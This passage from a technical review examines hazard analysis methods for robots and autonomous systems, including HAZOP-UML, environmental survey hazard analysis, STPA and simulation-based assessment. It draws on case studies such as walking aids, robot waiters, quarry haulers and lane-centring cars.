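HAZOP-UML can vary only the interactions that someone has drawn. Guiochet advises analysts to draw a separate sequence for each alternative course of events, such as a patient letting go of the handles halfway up. If they forget this one, they should still find it when they examine the condition "the patient holds both handles". But none of the nine conditions would lead them to consider a fallen patient using the robot to pull themselves up from the floor, so that situation needs its own use case.

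An earlier version of the method, described in *Experience with Model-Based User-Centered Risk Assessment for Service Robots* (Guiochet, Martin-Guillerez and Powell, 2010), began with a step that could help, a hazard analysis of the activity without any robot. Nurses know many of the ways patients fall when they stand up or try to reach something, and a team can collect these before it considers the robot.

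The diagrams and worksheets also have no place to record the surroundings, such as the light level, though a scenario that is safe in daylight may be dangerous in a dark corridor. Guiochet considers this an open problem. He leaves out hazards such as electrocution and explosion because machine standards already cover them.

For human actions, the guidewords describe what a person does but not why. A patient may hold only one handle because the other hand is weak, because they are carrying a cup, or because they think one is enough. The first case needs a different handle, the second somewhere to put the cup, and the third a clearer instruction. The worksheet has a column for causes, including human ones, but no prompts to help the analyst think of them.

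The state machine shows the robot's mode but not the mode the person believes it is in. A patient who thinks the robot is already in walking mode may step forward while it is still helping them stand. An analyst can add the patient's belief as another condition, much as the York decision tables include the robot's belief about the world.

The state machine is also deterministic, so the same event in the same mode always has the same result. This suits a programmed controller better than a learned component, which might recognise loss of balance in most patients but not in those who shuffle. The guideword "other than" covers the missed event, but the state machine doesn't show which patients are at risk or how often the robot will miss their loss of balance. The team has to analyse perception and the training data to find that out.

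Finally, the analyst has to decide what counts as one hazard. Guiochet lists falls caused by the robot separately from other falls because they need different treatment. Another analyst might combine them or divide them further, so SAPHARI's robot was not necessarily more dangerous than MIRAS, even though its list has 28 hazards and MIRAS's has 16. Guiochet considers this step the main limit of the method because it takes a high level of expertise, whereas engineers from several fields learned the rest in a few days.

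LAAS, the Toulouse laboratory that developed HAZOP-UML, no longer supports the software tool for it but reports that companies such as STERELA in France have adopted the method.

### Handing a part to a worker

The PHRIENDS robot could pass an object to a person. In a simplified sequence of three messages, the robot holds out a part and stops, the worker grips it, and the robot lets go. The following deviations show how an analyst could examine the worker and the robot together.

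| Message and guideword | Deviation | Possible harm | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker grips, before | The worker takes hold while the arm is still moving | The arm pulls or twists the worker's hand | Stop the arm on unexpected resistance |
| Worker grips, as well as | The worker also puts a hand between the part and the gripper | Trapped fingers | Leave enough space around the gripper |
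| Robot lets go, before | The gripper opens before the worker has a firm hold | The part falls on the worker's foot | Release only when the worker is carrying the weight |
| Robot lets go, no | The gripper stays closed | The worker tugs and falls back when it opens | Signal clearly when the part is free |

The first and third rows concern the order of actions, so an analyst who examined each action separately could easily miss them. The requirements can also conflict. If the robot waits for a firm pull before it lets go, it is less likely to drop the part, but a worker who does not know it is waiting for a pull may think the gripper has jammed.

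When the SAPHARI robot encounters a difficult situation, a worker can step in and guide it by hand. This brings the worker within reach of the arm just when the robot is having trouble. Even if the team lists this help as a safeguard, the analyst should also draw a sequence for it and ask what happens if the worker pushes too early, too hard or in the wrong direction.

### What the robot standards require

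ISO 10218 is the international standard for industrial robots. The first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine. The second part, which ISO (2025) revised at the same time, covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece, the program and the surrounding equipment.

Hazard identification has to cover the application as well as the robot, because the same arm can be safe in one job and dangerous in another. ISO contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The second part of the standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. A company that buys a force-limited arm still has to analyse what the arm will carry and where people will stand.

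The final draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2024) covers significant hazards in intended use and in misuse that the integrator, the company that builds the application, can reasonably foresee. ISO says it cannot list every significant hazard because applications vary too much. The draft has an annex of significant hazards for guidance and a separate clause on assessing the risk of contact between operators and moving parts.

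For risk assessment, the second part refers to ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, and does not list the HAZOP standard, IEC 61882, among its required references. Integrators can therefore choose another method, but guidewords are still a practical way to look for foreseeable misuse. For instance, applying "before" to the worker's grip identifies a specific action, and the integrator then has to judge whether it is foreseeable.

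ISO 10218 does not fully cover any of the three robots in Guiochet's projects. Its second part excludes healthcare robots and aids for people with physical impairments, which rules out MIRAS. It also leaves out the hazards of moving an arm on a mobile base, which matter for PHRIENDS and SAPHARI. A team that follows only this standard could therefore analyse the handover thoroughly but miss the hazards of the robot driving to the workbench.

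ISO 13482 covers robots that provide services outside industry. The 2014 edition was still current in June 2026, when its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. Guiochet reviewed robot standards, including the 2014 edition, and found that they recommended general risk management and design measures but gave no specific guidance on techniques for analysing risk.

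An earlier draft of the new edition, which ISO (2024) circulated for comment, also lists significant hazards. It states that not all of them apply to every robot, and calls for a risk assessment to determine the protective measures for each application. It has clauses on physical stress and posture, mental stress, autonomous decisions, and people's awareness of robots. These topics could serve as additional parameters in a HAZOP. For example, "less awareness" might describe a person who does not hear a quiet robot approaching from behind. The draft excludes medical devices, so it may not apply to a walking aid like MIRAS either.

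### Humanoid robots

*Model-Based Engineering, Safety Analysis and Risk Assessment for Personal Care Robots* describes a method for humanoid robots that is compatible with ISO 13482, using a SoftBank Robotics personal care robot as its example. Engineers model the robot's architecture, and software automatically runs analyses such as FMEA and fault trees on the model, which saves work when the design changes. But FMEA starts with component failures, so the team would still need something like HAZOP-UML to examine what the user does.

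A response that is safe for a wheeled robot may also be unsafe for a humanoid. A wheeled robot usually stays upright when someone presses the emergency stop, but a two-legged robot that needs power to balance may fall. Applying the guideword "as well as" to the stop gives "the robot stops and also falls over". The fall could injure a person the robot was helping to stand, who may have pressed the button because they felt unsafe. A team might therefore require the robot to lower itself before cutting the power, but the team would then have to decide how long the person can wait for the robot to stop.

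## Guidewords for encounters outside the robot's task

HAZOP-UML covers what a robot and its user do together. A walking frame in a care home will also encounter wet floors, visitors' dogs and residents who are not using it. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, argue that analysts who start from a robot's mission tend to overlook such encounters. As an example, they cite an earlier published analysis of MIRAS that recorded no hazards from anything in the robot's surroundings that was unrelated to its task.

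### The robot waiter

Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory came to this view in 2011, while analysing the design of a robot waiter that takes an order, fetches the drink from a bar and brings it to the customer. They broke this job into tasks and applied the SHARD guidewords to them, splitting "value" into "coarse" for impossible values and "subtle" for wrong but possible ones. The work was slow, and in six sessions they analysed only some of the tasks.

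The paper includes the results for one task, "pick up drink", as a representative sample covering nine failures of the arm, gripper or storage compartment. For example, the gripper may hold the cup too loosely and spill the drink, or the arm may smash into a closed compartment door and leave sharp pieces on the floor. The analysis led to useful requirements, such as proximity sensors on the arm and a gripper that stops the cup from spinning, but none of the nine listed consequences mentions a person.

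In the sessions, the team ended up talking less about failures and more about what the robot might encounter. A robot that crosses the room too fast may knock over a chair or hit a child, but the guidewords did not prompt the team to consider which. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that guideword lists such as SHARD and HAZOP look complete, so manufacturers may wrongly believe their hazard analysis is complete too.

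They therefore distinguish two kinds of interaction. A mission interaction is an encounter the robot needs for its job, such as handing a drink to a customer. A non-mission interaction is any other foreseeable encounter it must handle safely, such as driving round a guide dog asleep beside a table. On a driverless railway, fences prevent most non-mission interactions and staff deal with the rest. A robot waiter in a café has to handle them itself, and Dogramadzi and colleagues suspect that these interactions account for most of what an autonomous robot must be able to do.

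### The environmental survey step by step

Their method, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), starts with the place where the robot will work. Its guidewords are the kinds of things the robot could meet there. The examples below come from a survey for a robot that guides elderly people around a care home.

| Group | Guidewords | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Terrain areas, terrain surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, other features | Lift, polished tiles, full-height mirror, humidity |
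| Obstacles and simple objects | Point, linear, surface, volumetric (immovable, movable or moving) | Lamp, cable, spilt beads, heavy bookcase, suitcase on wheels, object falling off a table |
| Agents | Automatic machines, autonomous systems and other robots, animals, humans | Cleaning robot, cat, child playing with the robot |

The shapes describe how an object appears to the robot's sensors, so a doorstep is linear and a puddle is a surface. Agents differ from other moving things because they act with a purpose, so a dog chasing a rolling ball is an agent, while the ball is a simple object.

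Harper (2022), in *Perspectives on Functional Safety Assurance of Construction Robots and their Human-Robot Interaction*, reduces the procedure to roughly three steps:

1. Survey the place and list everything that might require the robot to do something, whether or not it concerns the robot's task.
2. For each item, work out how the robot has to interact with it.
3. Identify the harm that could result, and the functions and design features that would prevent it.

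For the third step, analysts can apply another set of guidewords to the encounter. A group studying a search-and-rescue robot used "failure to interact", "too little interaction" and "too much interaction", which resemble HAZOP's "no", "less" and "more". The robot was supposed to approach burning rooms, so it might fail to find the fire, stop too far away, or drive into the flames.

The worksheet has one row for each way an encounter could go wrong. This is a simplified version of the care-home entry for a staircase.

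| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Staircase |
| Intended interaction | The robot cannot climb stairs, so it treats them as a wall |
| Interaction failure | The robot does not notice the stairs and drives on |
| Consequences | The robot falls and may hit its user or damage property |
| Safety measures | Gate at the stairs, sensor pointing at the floor, protective stop, training for users |

The full entry classes six of its 12 safety measures as inherent, meaning that they prevent harm without the robot having to act. Five others are active safeguards, and one is an instruction to users. The inherent measures include a caution sign on the wall, although it only works if someone reads it. Dogramadzi and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might challenge some of the entries.

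Some measures add a new function to the design. The floor sensor, for example, requires the function "detect a drop and stop", which an analyst might not have derived from the task "guide the user to the destination". Dogramadzi and colleagues recommend doing the survey before the conventional analysis, so the team can apply FFA or HAZOP to the new function too. Using the prompt "provided when not required", the team would consider the possibility that the robot mistakes a dark carpet for a drop and stops abruptly. That could unbalance the user, who walks with one hand on the robot.

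### The Bristol trials

The laboratory tried the survey on three robots.

| Robot | Who carried out the survey | Published results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter | Four workshop participants, in less than two hours | Extract with three failures: slipping on the floor, losing track of position, falling at a doorstep | The group needed help from the method's developers |
| Search and rescue | A study group at the same workshop in September 2011 | Lists of features, and worksheet entries for burning rooms and a vertical drop | Nobody had enough experience of rescue work |
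| Guide for elderly people | One master's student in 2012, with some group sessions | List of features for a care home, and worksheets for some of them | The student did not survey a real care home |

The laboratory analysed only the waiter robot with both methods. The nine failures in the conventional sample all occur at the bar, whereas the three in the survey extract concern the floor, and one of those three could end with the robot falling on someone. Judging by these extracts, the two methods seem to find different hazards. But the paper gives no total for either analysis, so the number of hazards the survey added is unknown.

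The comparison would be weak even with totals. Different people did the two analyses, and the conventional one took six sessions while the survey took less than two hours. The developers who guided the survey group also knew what the first analysis had missed. A fairer test would give the same design to two independent teams, one for each method, and compare their lists.

The trials show that beginners can use the method, although not easily. The waiter group ignored one column of the worksheet because they found it hard to fill in. One workshop session became "a little chaotic" because the instructions didn't make clear that participants should finish each row before starting the next. Participants also needed to know roughly what the robot was for, since this determines where it goes and what it encounters there. The search-and-rescue group said the method made them consider issues they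 might otherwise have missed.

Dogramadzi and colleagues planned a complete survey for one application to test whether the method can find all the reasonably foreseeable hazards. Seven years later, Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, still described every use of the method as small or partial. Feedback from further workshops was generally positive, but most participants were robotics researchers and students, not safety engineers.

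### Harmless behaviour that provokes a dangerous reaction

The survey worksheet covers encounters in which the robot makes an error. But people may also react dangerously to a robot that is working correctly. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy notes that unusual behaviour can cause other machines to react too. For example, a second delivery robot might treat a stopped one as an obstacle and steer round it into a cycle lane.

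Analysts could look for such cases by adding a column for the other party's reaction and filling it in for normal behaviour as well as failures. For a delivery robot on a pavement, the results might look like this.

| Normal behaviour | Possible reaction | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops to let a pedestrian pass | The pedestrian cannot tell whether it will move again and steps into the road | Stop where the pavement is wide enough to pass |
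| The robot approaches quietly from behind | A startled pedestrian steps sideways in front of a cyclist | Make a continuous, gentle sound |
| The robot waits at the kerb | A driver brakes to let it cross, and the next car runs into the first | Wait further back until the road is clear |

*From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025), a risk assessment of a mobile robot, suggests that such reactions deserve attention. It gives its highest risk rating to four dangers. One is "surprise effect", which presumably means that the robot startles someone. The others are a vehicle or worker crushing the robot, obstacles on the ground, and unexpected failure of mechanical or electrical parts. Only the last would be a natural starting point for an FMEA. The assessment estimates that protective measures would reduce all four to a rating of 1.

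Engineers may find it hard to guess how strangers will react to a robot, so they need observations. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) reviews research on pavement delivery robots, including online surveys, experiments and analyses of YouTube videos. Only a few studies have observed mobile robots in busy streets. An analyst could take examples of reactions from the videos, but should not use them to estimate how often each reaction occurs, because people are more likely to upload odd encounters.

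Reactions and their consequences also vary between people. A robot that stops on a narrow pavement may be a nuisance to someone on foot but block the way for a wheelchair user. In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) say that the ethical hazards of assistive robots also differ between groups of users, so they call for people with a range of perspectives to take part in the assessment.

### Several machines in a quarry

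When machines work together, some of their reactions to one another depend on messages, and an analysis team can apply guidewords directly to those messages. *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, by Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, does this for an electric quarry where driverless haulers carry rock from one crusher to another. An excavator feeds the first crusher, and either a conveyor belt or a wheel loader fills the haulers. A site management system tells the haulers where to go and keeps them apart.

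The guidewords resemble SHARD's, with some additions for systems that have several receivers. "More" can mean that a message goes to too many machines, "less" that it goes to too few, and "reverse" that the sender and receiver are swapped. The rows below are simplified from the worksheet.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | The wheel loader's position arrives late | Lost GPS signal | A hauler does not keep a safe distance | Install roadside communication devices |
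| No | The position never reaches the hauler | Network unavailable | Human injury, unfinished mission | Give some messages priority over others |
| Other than | A hauler receives the wrong mission or path | Wrong command from a site manager | The hauler enters an area where people are working | Use an efficient networking protocol |

The last recommendation does not address its cause, because an efficient protocol would deliver a wrong command just as reliably as a correct one. A better requirement might be for each hauler to check its path against a map of restricted areas before it moves. The "late" row also needs a time limit. If a wheel loader is driving towards a hauler at 3 m/s, it is 6 m closer than a position message from two seconds ago indicates. The team could require the hauler to stop if its latest information is older than, say, half a second.

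Some hazards appear only when analysts consider two machines together. The first crusher has to pause while a full hauler leaves and an empty one moves under the conveyor. If the signal to pause arrives late, rock could fall onto the ground or onto a badly positioned hauler, even though the crusher is crushing and the hauler is driving as designed.

Ul Muram and colleagues then used the HAZOP results to draw fault trees for human injury, machine damage and mission failure. In the tree for human injury, the reasons a hauler may enter a restricted area include communication failure and failure to detect an obstacle. The team considers communication failure the most vulnerable point, but this ranking is a judgement because the published trees have no probabilities.

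The published communication table lists only faults, human errors and interference as causes. The study therefore does little to address a harder problem, in which every machine and message works as specified but the combination is still dangerous. For example, traffic control might correctly stop a hauler to let a wheel loader pass, but the stopped hauler might block the workers' escape route.

The HAZOP also covers only the messages that designers planned, so its worksheet would omit a visitor's pickup truck that does not transmit its position. A survey of the site could find the truck. It would also list the crusher as an automatic machine, but it would not reveal the late signal. The quarry is therefore a good reason to use both a HAZOP and a survey, although Harper recommends that builders who use robots carry out an environmental survey or an equivalent instead of older methods.

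### Can a survey be complete?

Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that their main categories cover everything a robot could meet, because everything is either background or an object, and every object has some shape. This is probably true, but full coverage is easy to achieve. "Things that move" and "things that do not move" also cover every object and would hardly help an analyst. The categories are useful only if they remind analysts of particular things, and Dogramadzi and colleagues accept that analysts must supply these from their own knowledge. They describe their choice of categories as arbitrary, though guided by an understanding of the problem.

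The results depend heavily on the survey itself. For example, a team that watches a street at 11 a.m. could fill in every category and still miss the school buses it might well have seen at 8 a.m.

The category an analyst chooses can also matter. The care-home list includes water on the floor both as an ambient condition and as a surface obstacle, which is harmless because the analyst considers it twice. A resident who has fallen and is lying still is a more serious case. The method defines agents as things that move purposefully, so an analyst could classify this person as a movable obstacle, which a robot might be allowed to push aside. The student avoided this problem by classifying people who are lying down as "humans".

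Combinations of features also make the analysis harder. The worksheet covers features one at a time, but a survey with 100 features has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, such as a wet floor beside a staircase. Harper and Caleb-Solly note that complexity and the number of combinations may limit how practical the method is.

They also admit that nobody derived the guidewords formally, so there is no rigorous basis for calling them complete. This could matter in court. British law requires developers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a developer who missed a hazard that a competent safety engineer would have found has not met that standard. A survey could help show that the developer considered every category of feature, but only if the categories are complete.

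Harper and Caleb-Solly therefore want to base the survey on an ontology, a formal classification of things, events and the relations between them. It would include boundaries that exist only by convention, such as the centre line of a road, because these affect how people behave. Harper's 2022 version of the guidewords makes a simpler improvement by separating shape from motion. The original scheme distinguished moving from stationary objects only if they were volumetric, so it had no obvious category for a hose that someone is dragging across a building site.

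In 2021 the Bristol laboratory was also using the survey to review a driverless vehicle's route systematically and choose test scenarios. Harper and Caleb-Solly expect even a formal classification to become incomplete when engineers apply it to real places. For example, junctions, bends and straight sections can form an endless variety of roads. With such a classification, engineers would still know which kinds of road they had not analysed and could exclude them from the vehicle's ODD.

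## Comparisons with STPA, and help from simulation and language models

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts ask who or what is supposed to keep a system safe, what commands they can give, and when each command would be dangerous. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed the theory behind STPA. *Defining a Modelling Language to Support Functional Hazard Assessment* (Hulse, Mbaye and Irshad, 2024) reports that industry interest in STPA is growing and that ISO 21448 suggests it for automated driving.

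### STPA step by step

Suppose a car has a lane-centring system that steers while a driver supervises. An STPA has four steps.

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the car leaving its lane.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. Here, the software controls the steering, and the driver can turn the wheel or switch the software off.
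3. They work out when each control action would be unsafe.
4. They follow the control loop to look for causes, and write a safety constraint for each unsafe action.

Every controller, whether a person or a program, has a "process model", a set of assumptions about the thing it controls. For a car's software, these might include the car's position in the lane and whether the driver is steering. If the process model is wrong, the controller can choose a dangerous action even when its logic is sound.

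*A Review of Hazard Identification Techniques for Autonomous Operations in Norwegian Aquaculture* (Yang, Utne and Thieme, 2018) lists four kinds of unsafe control action. The table compares them with guidewords and applies them to the car.

| Unsafe control action | Similar guidewords | Software steers | Driver takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided when needed | No, omission | Car drifts out of its lane | Nobody steers through roadworks that the software cannot handle |
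| Provided when unsafe | Commission, other than | Car steers towards a lorry alongside | Driver interrupts a necessary correction |
| Too early, too late or out of sequence | Early, late, before, after | Correction starts after the car has crossed the line | Driver reacts when the car is already leaving the road |
| Too short or too long | Less, more, part of | Car steers past the centre and out of the other side | Driver lets go before the software has resumed |

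The first three rows closely match SHARD's omission, commission, early and late. The fourth covers duration, which SHARD does not list separately. STPA has no separate prompt for a wrong value, so an analyst would have to record "steers too sharply" as an action that is unsafe in that situation.

STPA also uses guidewords to look for causes. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018) lists them with subcategories. STPA therefore differs from HAZOP mainly in what the analyst applies the guidewords to.

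### What the control loop adds

Yang and colleagues studied remotely operated underwater vehicles that inspect the nets of fish farms. If a vehicle responds slowly, its pilot may keep giving commands it cannot follow, and the vehicle may start to swing back and forth (pilot-induced oscillation).

A HAZOP team examining the command to the thrusters would find the delay with the guideword "late", but might record only that the vehicle moves later than intended. In STPA, the analyst also follows the feedback to the pilot and has to consider what the pilot does next. The hazard comes from the pilot's response, because the delay makes each correction arrive at the wrong moment.

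The process model is useful for handovers too. A driver may believe the lane-centring system is on when it has just switched itself off, so nobody steers. An analyst using HAZOP-UML has to add this belief as an extra condition, but in STPA it is part of the driver's process model. The analyst can then ask what feedback, such as a sound when the system switches off, would correct the belief.

STPA analysts also consider the context of each action. For example, switching off lane centring is harmless if the driver is steering but dangerous if the driver's hands are off the wheel. Considering context is less distinctive of STPA, because HAZOP analysts can combine deviations with traffic scenes, as the unmanned lorry team did.

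### The US lane-centring study

Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, used HAZOP, functional FMEA and STPA on the same generic design. The work ran from July 2015 to October 2016 at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre. For the HAZOP, the team applied seven guidewords to 24 functions and identified 113 malfunctions from the resulting 168 prompts. The STPA produced more than 1,000 causal factors.

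A malfunction is something the system does wrong, whereas a causal factor is a reason it might do so, so the difference in counts does not mean that STPA found about nine times as much. For example, "steers less than intended" is one malfunction that could have many causes, including a weak motor, low voltage, a badly aligned camera or a delayed message. If each of the 113 malfunctions had ten causes, a list of those causes would contain 1,130 entries.

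A fairer comparison would match results at the same stage of the analysis.

| Question | HAZOP and functional FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| What could the system do wrong? | Malfunctions from HAZOP | Unsafe control actions |
| Why could it happen? | Failure modes and faults from functional FMEA | Causal factors |
| What harm could follow at vehicle level? | Vehicle-level hazards | Vehicle-level hazards |

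Even these rows do not match exactly. An unsafe control action includes the context that makes it dangerous, so one malfunction may correspond to several unsafe control actions. A worn connector may also be a causal factor for several of them.

The team combined the potential vehicle-level hazards into one list and wrote five safety goals. Becker and colleagues attribute 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional safety requirements to the STPA process. STPA was productive, but the other methods might have found the same requirements. The project used the methods together, so its results do not show what a separate team would have found with HAZOP alone.

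### Four methods in three mining workshops

In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues worked with people from the Australian mining industry to compare four methods. They held three one-day workshops in 2021, on driverless haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting and a remotely operated coal plant. Eight or nine industry participants attended each.

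HAZOP was not among the methods. The participants used:

- HAZID, a guided discussion of hazards, their causes and their consequences;
- FMECA, a form of FMEA that also rates how critical each failure is;
- SAfER (Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience), which examines how people might make a decision, for instance by guessing, copying others or following a procedure;
- STPA.

STPA was the nearest substitute for HAZOP, and an engineer used to HAZOP would have recognised most of its worksheet. The worksheet had columns for a control action that was not given, or was given incorrectly, too soon, too late, in the wrong order or for the wrong duration.

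Hassall and colleagues report that all four methods identified similar information. They observed that participants struggled to focus FMECA on people instead of equipment. The STPA control diagram took time to draw, but it clarified the interactions and made the deviations reasonably easy to analyse. SAfER gave new insights into how people make decisions, although no workshop completed the analysis.

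Participants also rated the methods from 1 to 5.

| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

These differences are too small to support a ranking. The survey from the truck workshop is missing, and the other two surveys each had only two to five answers per question. If one person had rated STPA a point higher on each of the three effectiveness questions, it would have tied with SAfER. The participants were also volunteers, so they may have been more interested in new methods than most people in the industry.

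The ratings for ease of learning partly reflect participants' earlier experience with the methods. About half had formal training in HAZID and FMECA, but none had any in SAfER or STPA. Participants had 75 minutes for each method, including the introduction, which is very little time to learn and use an unfamiliar one.

The order of the methods is another problem, because every workshop began with HAZID and ended with STPA. By the afternoon the participants were probably more tired, but they also knew the system better and had already discussed many of its hazards. Changing the order between workshops would have helped separate these effects from those of the methods.

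Hassall and colleagues recommend further work on combining the methods. A team would first draw a control diagram, then use HAZID for an existing system or an FMECA based on STPA for a new one, and finally examine human decisions with a refined SAfER. The proposal is sensible, but the workshops tested the methods only separately.

### Recommendations from reviews

Hassall and colleagues also searched the literature, screening more than 600 papers and keeping 20. They found the comparisons between traditional and newer methods inconclusive. The better method depended on the application, the system's complexity and the analysts' experience.

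Yang and colleagues' review of underwater vehicles found that earlier analyses had concentrated on technical failures, mainly using fault trees, FMEA and records of past faults. Few had examined how software or human operators could fail. Yang and colleagues suggest STPA for the control structure, HAZOP or software FMEA for the programs, a human version of HAZOP for the operator's actions, and the categories from the Bristol environmental survey for the surroundings. They chose these methods for their features and did not test whether the combination finds more hazards.

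In *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, Downes and Chung tried to quantify such judgements by scoring pairs of methods on 16 features, including deviations, human error and complex dynamics. HAZOP combined with Leveson's accident model came first with 46 points. FMEA scored 28 when paired with either HAZOP or Leveson's model, and 0 when paired with FFA. But they admit that the case for their preferred pair is somewhat subjective. Several features, such as "safety constraint violation", also come from Leveson's approach, so a high score for that approach is unsurprising.

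### Separating the method from the analyst

When an STPA team finds hazards that a HAZOP team missed, the difference could be due to the people instead of the method. Suppose a HAZOP team finds 20 hazards and an STPA team finds 25, with 15 on both lists, so the STPA team has found ten that the HAZOP team missed. A second HAZOP team studying the same design might also find 25 hazards, including ten that the first team missed.

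Such differences between analysts are plausible. In Guiochet's projects, one analyst found five times as many deviations meaningful as another did for a similar robot. Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues note in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)* that even the list of functions often depends on which expert writes it. Hulse and colleagues point out that analysts may draw different kinds of diagrams of the same system, because the aviation and military standards do not prescribe which kind to use.

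A better experiment would therefore have at least two teams per method, with similar experience, the same system description and the same number of hours. Before counting the hazards, someone who does not know which team wrote which list should rewrite them at the same level of detail. Otherwise, one team could be credited with one hazard for "car leaves its lane", while another is credited with two for "car leaves its lane to the left" and "car leaves its lane to the right".

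The researchers should then examine each hazard that only one method found. If the other method's worksheet contained a suitable prompt, the team using it may have run out of time or dismissed the answer. In an analysis of the school-bus incident in Austin, for example, an STPA team that drew the remote assistant as a controller would have to ask when the answer "No" is unsafe. A HAZOP team that examined only the car's software might have no row for that answer, but one that treated the assistant's message as a data flow would, so even this difference between the methods depends partly on where the analysts draw the system boundary.

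### Where STPA has difficulty

The control structure, like a list of functions, can be incomplete. If the analysts leave out the remote assistant, they will not discover the omission by going through the four kinds of unsafe control action. They need to know the system well enough to draw the right controllers and to recognise which actions are dangerous in which contexts.

The work also grows quickly. Ten control actions with four prompts each give 40 questions. If the analysts consider three yes-or-no features of the context, such as whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, the number rises to 40 × 2³ = 320. They then have to look for the causes of every action they judge unsafe.

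Shared control adds difficulty because the structure can change during operation. The underwater vehicles in the review by Yang and colleagues have three modes, and the pilot has a different role in each.

| Mode | What the pilot does | Possible human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Steers with a joystick | Misses an obstacle, tangles the cable |
| Dynamic positioning | Sets a depth or a route while software controls the position | Enters the wrong route, takes over too early or too late |
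| Net tracking, still under research | Gives the vehicle a task and supervises | Gives the wrong task, fails to notice or diagnose a problem |

One diagram cannot represent all three modes accurately. Yang and colleagues recommend analysing each mode separately, then all three together, to find hazards that arise when modes interact. For example, a pilot may take over from the positioning software just as it is correcting for a current. Either command could be safe alone, but together they might push the vehicle into the net.

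Downes and Chung added the guideword "conflicting" for such cases. They also adapted the usual STPA control loop to mobile robots by showing several layers of behaviour with different priorities, such as keeping to a heading and avoiding a collision. Their version includes other vehicles because the result of a manoeuvre depends partly on what they do.

Another weakness of STPA, Hulse and colleagues argue, is that it treats physical behaviour less rigorously than methods that track the flow of energy, materials and signals. A control diagram for a braking system may show that the software commands the brakes and receives the wheel speed, but it does not show how heat builds up in the brakes during a long descent. The analyst has to add this from engineering knowledge.

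### Calculating consequences with a simulation

Analysts must fill in the consequences in a HAZOP or STPA worksheet. This is manageable for a valve that stays closed, but difficult when two machines keep reacting to each other. Engineers can instead build a model of the machines, introduce a deviation and calculate what happens.

Downes and Chung applied this idea to an unmanned aircraft that must stay at least 500 feet (152 m) horizontally from other aircraft. They used seven guidewords for its avoidance manoeuvre: "no", "wrong", "early", "late", "less", "more" and "conflicting". In one row of the HAZOP, the unmanned aircraft fails to detect another aircraft and does not turn. For each deviation, the analysts then work through the control loop, looking for design flaws and adding safety constraints.

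A rough calculation shows why "late" is hard to judge in a meeting. Suppose two aircraft are flying straight towards each other, and the unmanned one can accelerate sideways at 3 m/s². If the other aircraft holds its course, the unmanned one needs √(2 × 152 / 3), or about 10 seconds, to move 152 m to the side. If the other pilot turns to the same side at 1 m/s², their sideways separation accelerates at only 2 m/s², and reaching 152 m takes more than 12 seconds. Starting the turn 11 seconds before they would meet is early enough if the other aircraft holds its course, but too late if it turns to the same side.

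With a simulation, engineers can repeat this calculation for many speeds, angles and reactions. They can also combine deviations that a HAZOP team often considers only one at a time, such as a late turn and an error in the estimated distance.

Downes and Chung connected their simulation to a Bayesian network based on the HAZOP table. As the simulated encounter develops, the network updates the probability of each possible deviation, which an engineer can use to trace a near miss to a possible design flaw. Downes and Chung had built the model and explored several hazardous encounters, but had not yet asked specialists to assess the results. They planned a questionnaire to find out whether experts could predict the same outcomes without the model. This would be a useful test, because a simulation adds little if experts can already predict its results.

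#### NASA's proposal for functional hazard assessment

Mbaye and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center propose a broader use of computers in functional hazard assessment, the civil aviation form of FFA. They focus mainly on new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis and drones for disaster relief. Analysts have little experience with these aircraft, which may also have to cope with bad weather without a pilot.

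Their process has three steps:

1. Engineers collect information from incident reports and earlier operations. Language-processing software can search large collections of reports, while an analyst decides what is relevant.
2. They describe the system's functions and connections in a formal modelling language.
3. They simulate faults, combinations of faults and changes in the surroundings, and repeat the simulations when the design or the operating data change.

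Engineers could then rate the severity of a fault, such as a drone losing power, at many more urban and rural locations than a team could discuss.

Hulse and colleagues developed the Functional Reasoning Design Language, a modelling language for the second step. In many diagrams, an arrow from one function to another suggests that a failure affects only what comes later. The new language also shows effects in the opposite direction. For example, a blocked valve reduces the flow downstream, but it also raises the pressure upstream. An analyst who followed only the arrows could miss the risk of a pipe bursting upstream.

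NASA's computational process is still a proposal, so no results yet show how many more hazards it finds. Mbaye and colleagues want it to support analysts, not replace them. They acknowledge that simulations take considerable effort to build and check, and still reflect the analyst's assumptions.

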